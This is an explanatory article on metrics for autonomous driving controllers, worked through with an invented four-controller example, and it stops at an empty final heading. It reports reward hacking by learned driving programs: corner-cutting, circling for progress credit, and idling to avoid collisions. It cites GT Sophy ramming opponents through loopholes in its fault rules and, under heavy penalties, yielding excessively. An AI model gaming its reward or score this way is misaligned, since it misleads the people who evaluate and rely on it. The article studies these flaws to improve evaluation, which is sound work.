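# Metrics for evaluating autonomous driving controllers, and how progress and efficiency measures can reward the wrong behaviour

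## What a driving score measures, and an example to test it on

A driving score is a number that summarises how well an automated vehicle drives. Researchers use such scores to compare driving programs and to check whether a new version of a program improves on the old one. Most scores start from a few quantities taken from a log of the vehicle's movements: whether it hit anything, how far it got along its road or track, and how long that took. These quantities usually go together with good driving, but not always. For example, a car that never moves hits nothing, and a car that cuts every corner finishes sooner than one that keeps to the middle of its lane.

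### Controllers and runs

A controller is the program that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, throttle and braking. A conventional controller is a chain of modules that engineers design separately. Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, had around thirty, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). A learned controller, often called a policy in research papers, gets its behaviour from training and is usually a neural network. In imitation learning, the network copies the recorded actions of an expert, typically a human driver. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward.

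*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learned controller may output either a steering command or a planned path. If it outputs a path, a simpler tracking routine has to convert the path into steering and pedal commands.

A run, or episode, is one attempt at a route or track, from the start to completion, failure or time-out. Many times a second, the controller reads the sensors and issues a command, the vehicle moves, and the test software logs the result. The rules for ending a run vary. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists the common ones: a collision, arrival at the goal, straying two or three metres from the intended path, standing still for 30 to 60 seconds, or reaching a time limit, which can be 8 seconds for crossing a junction or 300 for a whole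 route. These rules affect any score because they determine how much distance and time is counted. If a crash ends the run, for example, the car's distance and time both stop increasing.

### Closed-loop and open-loop evaluation

In closed-loop evaluation the controller's actions move the vehicle and so change what it faces next. Open-loop evaluation scores a planned path against a recording that the plan cannot change. The traditional open-loop measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions and the positions of the recorded driver at the same moments:

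error = (1/T) × Σ distance(planned position at t, recorded position at t), for t = 1 to T

Suppose a controller always steers a little too far to the right. In an open-loop test, the next frame of the recording puts the car back where the human driver had it, so the error stays at a few centimetres however long the test lasts. In a closed-loop test, each step begins where the last one ended, so the errors add up and the camera soon shows a view from the edge of the road. If the expert always drove near the centre, the network's training data has no examples of how to get back there. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that an open-loop test cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover, and that its results are at best supporting evidence.

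*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared displacement error with closed-loop simulation results for seven published controllers. The rank correlation was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller errors should go with better driving, but with only seven controllers, one of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest displacement error but came second from last in the simulator.

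*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that ignored its cameras and used only the car's own recent motion, yet reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on a standard data set. About three quarters of the scenes in that data set were simple straight driving, so continuing as before was usually close to what the human driver did.

Closed-loop testing also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues mention that it takes hours of computing for each controller and that results vary widely between repeats. Simulated streets also never look exactly like real ones. Both kinds of test therefore remain in use, and a result means little unless the reader knows which kind produced it.

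The main test beds differ on this point. CARLA is an open-source simulator of town and highway driving, with traffic, weather and artificial sensors. Bench2Drive (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA, each with one awkward situation such as a highway merge or an unprotected turn. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports that each route is about 150 m long. The nuPlan benchmark uses recordings of real traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes its 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and a simulator that lets a controller drive through the recorded scenes in closed loop. NAVSIM takes one recorded moment, asks the controller for one plan, and moves a simulated car along that plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

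Dauner and colleagues present NAVSIM as a middle ground. It is open-loop by the definition above, since the plan cannot affect the traffic, but it checks the simulated car for collisions and progress instead of measuring its distance from the human driver's path.

Racing is the other large setting. Some of it is done only in simulation and some with scale models, mainly on RoboRacer (formerly F1TENTH), a platform of roughly one-tenth-size cars. According to *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025), RoboRacer researchers compare controllers by lap time and collision rate, among other measures.

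### Scores that rank and rewards that train

A score works in two stages. A rule G gives each run a number, and the average over N runs gives the controller's score J:

J = (1/N) × [G(run 1) + G(run 2) + … + G(run N)]

If controller A has a higher J than controller B, A is better by that score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses this framework to connect evaluation with training. A reward function is the step-by-step score that a reinforcement-learning controller learns to maximise. Ignoring any discount for later steps, the sum of the rewards over one run is a G, and the average of those sums over many runs is a J. A reward function therefore also ranks controllers, and training pushes the controller towards the top of that ranking.

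Training rewards and driving scores also often use the same quantities. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, trained scale-model cars on a reward that consists mainly of the distance gained along the track in each step, divided by the time the step took, with a deduction for collisions. Averaged over a lap, the distance-over-time term measures speed along the track, and it would work equally well for ranking finished controllers.

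A flaw therefore favours the same wrong behaviour whether it is in a score or a reward function. If cutting corners raises the number, a corner-cutter will rank first, and training will tend to produce one. Training is probably the harsher test, because a ranking can only promote faulty controllers that somebody has entered, while training searches through many behaviours and may find one that nobody had in mind. The same number is often used as both reward and score. Delavari and colleagues cite more than fifty papers that report average reward as an evaluation result. A controller that has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward function will do very well on that measure, so only a different measure can reveal the flaw.

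This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people or programs start to aim at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined the effect across a wide range of simulated environments and pairs of true and stand-in rewards. With high probability, optimising the stand-in reward increased the true reward at first but reduced it past some point, so an early improvement is poor evidence that a measure is sound.

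The CARLA driving benchmark changed the penalty formula of its public leaderboard because entrants could gain by choosing the best moment to stop. A measure can also favour standing still when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the comfort measure in Bench2Drive, which divides a run into one-second pieces and counts the share in which acceleration, turning and jolting stay within limits. A stationary car passes every piece, and across eight controllers the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary, so it mostly measured how long each car had been stuck. Scoring comfort per metre driven, along with some repairs to the code, reduced the correlation to 0.06.

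### Families of measures

Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA and found 95 different measures, which they sort into four families. Task progress includes the success rate and route completion, the share of the planned route that the car covers. Safety, which they group with comfort, includes collisions, other rule violations such as running a red light, and how far the car strays from the middle of its lane. Efficiency means completion time and average speed. Overall quality includes measures meant to cover everything at once, namely average reward and composites such as CARLA's "driving score", which combines progress with penalties.

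The categories overlap, and the review lists distance driven under both progress and efficiency. Its table of common measures cites 35 papers for collision rate but only 14 for lane deviation, so a controller that keeps to one side of its lane would go unnoticed in much of this literature.

Two papers can also use the same name for different metrics, so anyone comparing them has to read the definitions first. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), "route completion" is the number of routes a car finishes within one episode, which can exceed one, whereas in the review it is the percentage of a single route that the car completes.

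### Four controllers on one road

An invented example makes it easier to see how the measures differ. The route is 1,000 m long, measured along the centreline, the reference line down the middle of the lane. Its left and right bends add up to 720 degrees of turning. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.8 m, so a centred car has 0.85 m on each side. Four controllers each make 100 runs, with a time limit of 200 s per run. To keep the arithmetic simple, every car that moves holds a constant speed from the start.

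| Controller | Behaviour | Outcome of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Drives at 10 m/s in the middle of the lane | All finish, in 100 s |
| Inside | Drives at 10 m/s, but 0.8 m towards the inside of every bend | All finish, in 99 s |
| Hasty | Drives at 20 m/s | 60 finish, in 50 s; 40 crash at 500 m, after 25 s |
| Parked | Never moves | All reach the time limit at 0 m |

Steady is the intended behaviour. The other three each go wrong in a way that some common measure overlooks or even favours.

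Inside saves its one second only by taking a shorter path. A bend of radius R that turns through an angle θ, in radians, has length R × θ along the centreline. A car 0.8 m closer to the inside follows an arc of length (R − 0.8) × θ, which saves 0.8 × θ metres whatever the radius. The bends add up to 720 degrees, or about 12.57 radians, so the car saves about 10 m over the whole route, which takes one second at 10 m/s. (This ignores the small loss from crossing the lane between a left-hand bend and a right-hand one.) But the car takes every bend with only 5 cm between its side and the lane marking, so a small steering error or a gust of wind would put it over the line.

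Hasty is the only one of the four that ever hits anything. It is also twice as fast as Steady and arrives safely in most of its runs, so its ranking depends heavily on how a score weighs speed against crashes. Parked is a crude example that no engineer would put on the road, but the leaderboard entrants and the stuck cars in Bench2Drive behaved fairly similarly.

To test any measure, we calculate it for all four controllers and check whether Steady ranks first. If Steady doesn't, we identify which controllers rank above it and why.

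## Counting collisions

The collision-free rate is the share of runs that end without a collision:

collision-free rate = (runs without a collision) / (all runs)

In the example, Steady, Inside and Parked each score 100% and Hasty scores 60%. The measure separates Hasty, the only controller that crashes, from the others, but it does not distinguish Steady, which drives well, from Inside, which cuts corners, or Parked, which never moves.

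### Per run, per kilometre or per hour

The rate also depends on how long the runs are. Suppose a controller has on average λ collisions per kilometre, spread evenly and independently along the road. Its chance of covering L kilometres without a collision is

P(no collision) = exp(−λ × L)

At λ = 0.02 collisions per km, or one every 50 km, 99.7% of 150 m runs (the length of a Bench2Drive route) are collision-free, compared with only 78% of 12.4 km runs. The driving is the same in both tests, so a collision-free rate means little without the run length.

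Dividing the number of collisions by the distance driven removes this dependence. Hasty drives 60 full runs of 1 km and 40 half runs of 0.5 km, a total of 80 km in 4,000 seconds.

| Controller | Collision-free rate | Collisions per km | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Inside | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty | 60% | 0.5 | 36 |
| Parked | 100% | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

Parked has no rate per kilometre because it has driven no kilometres. That is the right answer, since a car that has not moved has given no evidence about its driving. (An evaluation script that replaces 0/0 with 0 would make Parked look perfect again.)

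Any controller can lower its collisions per hour by waiting, and Parked gets a perfect zero. If Hasty's 40 crashed cars sat on the road until the 200 s limit instead of ending their runs, its rate would fall from 36 per hour to 13 with the same crashes. Collisions per 1,000 time steps, a common variant in simulation, has the same weakness and also depends on how many steps the simulator runs per second. Going from ten steps per second to twenty would halve Hasty's rate from 1 collision per 1,000 steps to 0.5.

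None of these denominators corrects for how difficult the driving is. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, reports tests of a dummy controller that drives straight ahead at constant speed. It averaged 93.1 out of 100 on the benchmark's collision score over the full training data, but the same controller averaged 68.6 after the designers filtered out easy and faulty scenes. Part of that drop arose because they counted a scene as easy if the controller did well in it.

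The counts also don't measure how hard the car hits. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 20 m/s carries four times the energy it has at 10 m/s. Testers can log the relative speed at impact, but the average of those speeds is a poor summary. A controller with four crashes at 20 m/s has an average impact speed of 20 m/s. If it also had sixteen bumps at 1 m/s, the average would drop to 4.8 m/s, although the driving would be worse. Adding up the squared impact speeds and dividing by the distance driven avoids this problem.

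### What counts as a collision

Simulators usually treat each road user as a rectangular box seen from above. In nuPlan, a collision occurs when the tested car's box overlaps a tracked object's box (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*). Boxes are a little larger than the things inside them, and automatic labelling sometimes puts them in the wrong place. The NAVSIM team found recorded human drivers who "collided" with misplaced boxes, and removed scenes in which the human driver's overall score was below 80 out of 100.

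Many published collision rates cannot be compared because papers calculate them differently. In research on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, Dauner and colleagues found that papers differed in how they averaged collision rates over time, which objects and frames they left out, and how fine a grid they used to check for overlap.

A collision count can miss a car that leaves the road. On a race track with walls, a car that runs wide hits something, but on an open road it may end up in a field without touching anything, and its run is then collision-free. nuPlan and NAVSIM catch this with a second check, drivable area compliance, which a car fails if it leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas. In NAVSIM, a car fails if even one corner of its bounding box is outside the drivable area.

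Another choice is whether the first collision ends the run. Suppose the example road had a second hazard at 800 m, where Hasty also crashed in 40% of attempts. If a crash ends the run, only 60 cars reach the second hazard and 24 of them crash there, for a total of 64 collisions. If crashed cars recover and carry on, all 100 reach it and the total is 80. Stopping at the first collision therefore leaves out later ones, and means that the far end of the route is tested mostly by cars that were doing well.

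Letting runs continue after a collision creates a counting problem. In a simulator running at ten steps per second, a car that scrapes along a barrier for two seconds is in contact for twenty steps. That could count as one collision or twenty, so the rules have to specify when one collision ends and the next begins.

### Who is at fault

A car can also be hit without being at fault. nuPlan and NAVSIM count only at-fault collisions, and both use the same three cases to identify them. The last two rows of the table follow from what these cases leave out.

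| Contact | Fault of the tested car? |
|---|---|
| The car hits something stationary | Yes |
| The front of the car hits a moving road user | Yes |
| Contact with the side of the car while it is in a junction or in more than one lane | Yes |
| A moving road user hits its side while it is within one lane, away from a junction | No |
| A moving road user hits it from behind | No |

An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the collision score from 1 to 0. A collision with a static object, such as a traffic cone, reduces it to 0.5, though in NAVSIM a second one reduces it to 0. Both benchmarks multiply the rest of the score by the collision score, so a collision score of 0 makes the total 0.

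The fault rules exist because recorded traffic does not react to the tested controller. Suppose the human driver in a recording pulled away as soon as the light turned green, and the car behind followed. If the controller waits one second longer, the recorded car behind drives into it, whereas a real driver would have braked. Counting that collision would penalise the controller for a limitation of the simulator.

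The rules are only a rough substitute for judgement, and they err in both directions. Dauner and colleagues report an at-fault collision rate of about 2% for PDM-Hybrid, the refined version of the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. Some of those collisions were probably unavoidable. The simulator shows the planner only objects that were visible from the original car, so a vehicle can suddenly appear right in front of the simulated car.

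Conversely, a controller that brakes hard for no reason or stops in the road is never at fault when the car behind runs into it. This is a known problem on real roads. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, cites research in which 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation into inappropriate hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, General Motors' former driverless subsidiary, after several were hit from behind. The investigation closed in August 2024 after a software recall.

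Counting collisions regardless of fault can make a controller overcautious when the count is part of its reward function. Sony AI trained a racing program, GT Sophy, to compete against expert human players in the video game *Gran Turismo Sport*. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), early versions received a penalty for every collision they were in, whoever caused it. As a result, they sometimes braked near opponents or gave way when one approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained a version with very large penalties. It pulled off to the side of the track, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

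The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the program caused. The team had too few labelled examples to train a classifier for blame, so it wrote rules by hand, based partly on conversations with race stewards. Every version of the rules had loopholes that let the program hit opponents without a penalty. In a test about a week before the first public race, in July 2021, the program's cars rammed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively.

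Sony AI combined the approaches in a new reward function. It had a small penalty for any contact, a further penalty for rear-ending that grew with the square of the relative speed and, on one track, another for collisions that the program had more likely caused. The small general penalty closed the loopholes. The excessive caution did not return, which Sony AI attributes to other changes, as the program had become better at driving near other cars and trained against better-behaved opponents. In a separate experiment, programs that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from all other cars. The same penalty can therefore produce different behaviour depending on the program's skill and the traffic around it, so a collision rule that works in one setting may need testing again in another.

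### Near misses

Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car approaching something straight ahead, it is

time-to-collision = gap / closing speed

A car 15 m from a stationary truck will hit it in 1.5 s at 10 m/s and in 0.75 s at 20 m/s. At every moment of a run, nuPlan calculates this time to collision by projecting the tested car and the objects around it forward in steps of 0.1 s. The run passes if the smallest value is above 0.95 s. NAVSIM uses steps of 0.3 s and a limit of 0.9 s. Both ignore certain cases, such as an object behind the car.

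The main benefit of counting near misses is that they are more frequent than collisions, so differences between controllers show up in fewer runs. In Dauner and colleagues' results for PDM-Hybrid on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the planner lost 2 points out of 100 on at-fault collisions and 7 on time-to-collision. Counting near misses also helps to separate a controller that keeps its distance from one that has avoided collisions by luck.

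However, the recorded human drivers lost 6 points on time-to-collision in the same scenarios. Either they took risks that often, or the test also penalizes some ordinary driving in dense traffic. A small difference between two controllers on this measure is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

Time-to-collision also misses some dangerous situations. If one car follows another at the same speed with a 2 m gap, the closing speed is zero and the time-to-collision is infinite, yet the following car could not react in time if the lead car braked. The metric may also miss a car that passes a cyclist with 5 cm to spare, because the car's straight-line path never touches the bicycle. Parked, the controller that never moves, still has a perfect record because it never closes on anything.

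### How much a clean record proves

Steady had no collisions in 100 runs, but its true collision rate need not be zero. If each run has an independent chance p of a collision, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a controller completes 100 runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is 3.0%. For the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, the bound is 1.4%. A controller that crashes in about one run in 33 has a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

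The same approximation works for distance. Steady's 100 km without a collision show, at this level of confidence, only that its rate is below about 0.03 collisions per km, or one every 33 km. The Bench2Drive routes total about 33 km, so completing them all without a collision is compatible with a rate as high as one every 11 km, although these routes are unusually eventful.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but often they aren't. If the simulator repeats the same scene with the same traffic and the controller always reacts the same way, 100 runs give no more information than one. Variety in routes, weather and traffic matters as much as the number of runs.

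Hasty's 60 collision-free runs out of 100 give a 95% range of roughly 50% to 69% for its true collision-free rate, so another controller with 65 out of 100 would not be clearly better.

### Disengagements on public roads

Serious collisions on real roads are so rare that a small test fleet may go years without one. For a long time the usual substitute was the disengagement, a moment when the automated system hands over control or a human takes it. Dividing the distance driven by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement. (NVIDIA's "autonomy" percentage of 2016 also counts human interventions, but sets them against time.)

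The figures came mainly from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles in the state and published yearly reports from companies testing them. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers the year to November 30, 2025, in which companies drove more than 9 million test miles. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Fleets with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, did not have to report disengagements.

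This measure is a poor way to rank companies. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre. A cautious safety driver who takes over early lowers the score, while one who waits to see whether the car recovers raises it, so the measure rewards the riskier habit. The definition of a disengagement was also unclear. The California State Assembly paper describes it as a takeover after a detected failure or when safety requires one. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies that read the rule differently could report very different numbers for the same driving. The DMV dropped the reports in 2026 because, in its view, they did not provide meaningful safety insights.

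### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Crashes per million miles are a more direct measure, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven far enough for the figure to be meaningful. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 figures, in which its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles without a human driver than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure for the reduction as 82%. Together, the two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes against an expected 1,025, or 0.7 per million miles against 3.8. Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

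The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true Waymo rate would be between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, well below the human rate.

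Any remaining doubt is therefore mostly about the comparison with human drivers, because the human figure has to come from similar roads and count the same kinds of crash. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data is much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. That is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentage, but only a very large error in the counts would reverse the result.

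Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, accept that robotaxis crash less, but argue that crash rates miss rides that go badly wrong for passengers or people nearby without the car hitting anything. An average can also hide a weakness in one setting. In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Construction zones make up a small part of 271 million miles, so a fleet could handle them badly and still have an excellent overall crash rate.

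### California's new reporting rules

California replaced disengagement reports with a wider set of measures on April 28, 2026. The state DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must now submit. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
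| Collisions | Within 5 days, then monthly | Within 5 days, then monthly | Within 5 days, then monthly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, where a human must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |

Since July 1, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company must normally pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

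The rules also require makers of ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing before moving to the next (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Even with no crashes, 50,000 miles would only show that the crash rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is about fifteen times the human rate in the IIHS study. Most of the assurance would have to come from the safety case that the rules also require, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

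Hard braking works as a near-miss measure. It is recorded when a car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by 3 m/s or more, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. It might reveal the needless braking that leads to rear-end collisions, but only in test fleets, because companies do not have to report it for deployed vehicles.

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report of an immobilisation must include how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The California State Assembly paper notes that, until now, the DMV learned of such stops only from social media and the news. Like Parked, a robotaxi stuck at a junction has a perfect collision record as long as nobody runs into it.

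## Measuring progress along a road or track

A careful car and a stationary one can both record zero collisions, so most driving scores also include progress, the distance a vehicle has advanced along the centreline. Progress differs from odometer distance, which also increases when a car weaves or drives in circles without getting nearer to its destination.

Route completion is progress divided by the length of the route.

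| Controller | Average route completion | Average progress after 50 s |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 500 m |
| Inside | 100% | 505 m |
| Hasty | 80% | 800 m |
| Parked | 0% | 0 m |

Route completion ranks Parked last, unlike the collision-free rate, and ranks Hasty below Steady because 40 of Hasty's runs end halfway. Steady and Inside still tie, since both always finish. If the test stops every run after 50 s, however, Inside moves slightly ahead of Steady, and Hasty moves far ahead of both despite its crashes, because progress in a fixed time measures speed.

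### From a position to a distance

The scoring software stores the centreline as a list of points and records how far each one is from the start. Each time it receives the car's position X, it takes three steps:

1. It finds the piece of centreline closest to the car. Call the two ends of that piece P and Q.
2. It drops a perpendicular from the car onto the piece. The foot of the perpendicular lies a fraction t of the way from P to Q, where t = (X − P) · (Q − P) / |Q − P|² and the dot is the scalar product of two vectors. If t comes out below 0 or above 1, the software uses 0 or 1.
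3. It converts the foot into a distance from the start: s = s(P) + t × |Q − P|.

Suppose P is 200 m from the start and Q is 10 m further on. A car 4 m past P and 0.8 m to the left of the line has t = 0.4 and s = 204 m. A car 4 m past P and exactly on the line has the same values. The projection discards the sideways distance, so progress doesn't measure the car's position across the road.

Some programs use the nearest stored point instead of the perpendicular. If the points are 5 m apart, the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the software reads its position ten times a second, four readings out of five show no progress and the fifth shows 5 m. The total is still about right, but any rule about progress per reading has to allow for these jumps.

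Closed circuits need one more correction, because s goes back to zero at the start line. On a 1,000 m lap, a car that moves from 999 m to 1 m has advanced 2 m, but subtraction gives −998 m. Worse, a car that reverses over the line from 1 m to 999 m is credited with 998 m of progress. The usual remedy is to add or subtract a full lap when two consecutive readings differ by more than half a lap.

### Final, furthest and summed progress

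Once the software has a value of s for every reading, it can calculate a result from those values in several ways. Suppose a car drives to 600 m, backs up to 550 m, drives on to 700 m and rolls back to 680 m.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final progress | s at the end minus s at the start | 680 m |
| Furthest progress | Highest s during the run minus s at the start | 700 m |
| Signed sum | All changes in s, with backward ones negative | 680 m |
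| Forward-only sum | All forward changes in s, ignoring backward ones | 750 m |

The signed sum always equals final progress, because every intermediate position appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_(T−1)) = s_T − s₀

Rewarding the change in distance along the track between steps is convenient for training because the controller gets a reward at every step, and the rewards still add up to the distance gained. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward as a stand-in for lap time, which is available only once per lap and gives little indication of which actions helped. Bári and Palkovics (2025), in *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar*, used the same measure for a simulated car with a separate motor on each wheel.

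AlpaSim, a closed-loop benchmark from NVIDIA, measures final progress. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which projects the car's last position onto the recorded human driver's path and divides the distance along the path to that point by the path's total length. Scoring stops when the car first collides, leaves the road, or strays at least 4 m from the recorded path.

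Furthest progress doesn't fall if the car rolls back at the end, but it depends on a single reading. One faulty GPS position 100 m ahead of the car would raise the result permanently, whereas it would affect final progress only if it were the last reading.

The forward-only sum is the least reliable of the four because it also adds up measurement noise. Suppose Parked stands still, but its measured position, read ten times a second, alternates between two points 0.3 m apart. Five of those readings each second count as forward moves, so the sum grows by 1.5 m per second and reaches 300 m at the time limit, which would give Parked a route completion of 30%.

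### Why cutting corners pays

A car that takes a bend of radius R on a line d metres inside the centreline drives only R − d metres for every R metres that its projection moves. For every metre it drives, it therefore earns

credit per metre = R / (R − d)

With R = 20 m and Inside's offset of d = 0.8 m, this is 20 / 19.2, or 4.2% more than a car on the centreline gets. At R = 200 m the gain would be only 0.4%. But wider bends are also longer, which cancels out the smaller gain, so Inside saves the same 10 m whatever the radii of its bends.

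Inside stays in its lane, so its gain is small. The formula has no lane markings in it, though, and the gain grows quickly once a car leaves the road. On a 90-degree bend with a radius of 20 m:

| Distance inside the centreline | Distance driven | Progress earned | Credit per metre driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 31.4 m | 31.4 m | 1.00 |
| 0.8 m | 30.2 m | 31.4 m | 1.04 |
| 5 m | 23.6 m | 31.4 m | 1.33 |
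| 10 m | 15.7 m | 31.4 m | 2.00 |
| 15 m | 7.9 m | 31.4 m | 4.00 |

The table leaves out the driving needed to reach the inner arc and return from it. In practice, a car that ignored the road would cut diagonally across the bend. If it left the road 50 m before this bend and rejoined it 50 m after, it would drive 99 m and be credited with 131 m of progress.

Whether cutting corners raises the score depends on how the designer uses progress. Route completion stops at 100%, so a vehicle that cuts corners and finishes scores no higher than any other that finishes. Cutting corners helps when the score divides progress by time, when a time limit stops the run early, or when the vehicle keeps lapping a circuit. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes a version of the company's racing program, GT Sophy, that was trained without any penalty for leaving the track.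 On the game's copy of the Le Mans circuit, this version lapped faster by cutting corners, but the game's rules would have given it 28 seconds of penalties.

### Jumping ahead where a course folds back

The projection can also jump from one part of the centreline to another. For example, suppose two parallel straights are 20 m apart and connected by a hairpin with a radius of 10 m. A car on the first straight, 100 m before the hairpin, turns off and drives directly towards the second. For the first 10 m, the closest point on the centreline is still on the first straight. Once the car passes the midpoint, the closest point is on the second straight, 100 + 31.4 + 100 ≈ 231 m further along the course. The progress measure therefore credits the car with about 231 m when it has driven only just over 10 m.

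Signed progress doesn't stop a car from getting credit for a shortcut, because the car does end up next to a later part of the course. A car that stays on the track can trigger the same error where the track crosses over itself on a bridge. If the software ignores height, the projection may jump to the upper road as the car passes underneath.

### Circling and shuttling

A score that adds forward movement but doesn't subtract backward movement can also be exploited. A car that repeatedly drives 10 m forward and 10 m back earns 10 m per round trip. At 10 m/s, ignoring the time needed to change direction, each round trip takes 2 seconds. In the 200 seconds of the example, the car could make 100 round trips and earn 1,000 m, for a route completion of 100%, without ever being more than 10 m from the start.

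Driving in a circle has the same effect, since half of each circle points forward. Knox and colleagues present this as a common flaw in reward functions, where the controller keeps circling to collect rewards for progress and never reaches the goal. They found no blatant case in the 19 papers they reviewed on reinforcement learning for driving. They suspect this is because researchers mostly adjusted their reward functions by trial and error, and would have noticed a car driving in circles.

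Counting backward movement as negative closes this loophole on an open route. The signed sum depends only on where the car starts and ends, so a full circle or round trip adds zero, and the car can increase the total only by finishing further along the route.

On a closed circuit this guarantee fails. A car could leave a circular track of radius 100 m and drive circles of radius 10 m around the track's centre. Each small circle is only 63 m long, but the car's projection sweeps along the entire track, so the car is credited with a full lap of 628 m. Every change in s is positive, so no progress is subtracted. This is corner-cutting with an offset of 90 m, and preventing it requires a limit on the car's distance from the centreline.

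A progress measure that corrects for direction twice can reward travelling the wrong way. *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (Ghisi, Essenziale and colleagues, 2026) defines progress as the current position along the track minus the previous one, then multiplies it by −1 whenever the motorbike points more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track. A bike riding the wrong way already has negative progress under this definition, so multiplying by −1 would turn it into a reward. The rule works only if the distance is unsigned before the multiplication. The reward function also includes a separate penalty for moving backwards, which might hide such an error.

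### Checkpoints, caps and tolerance bands

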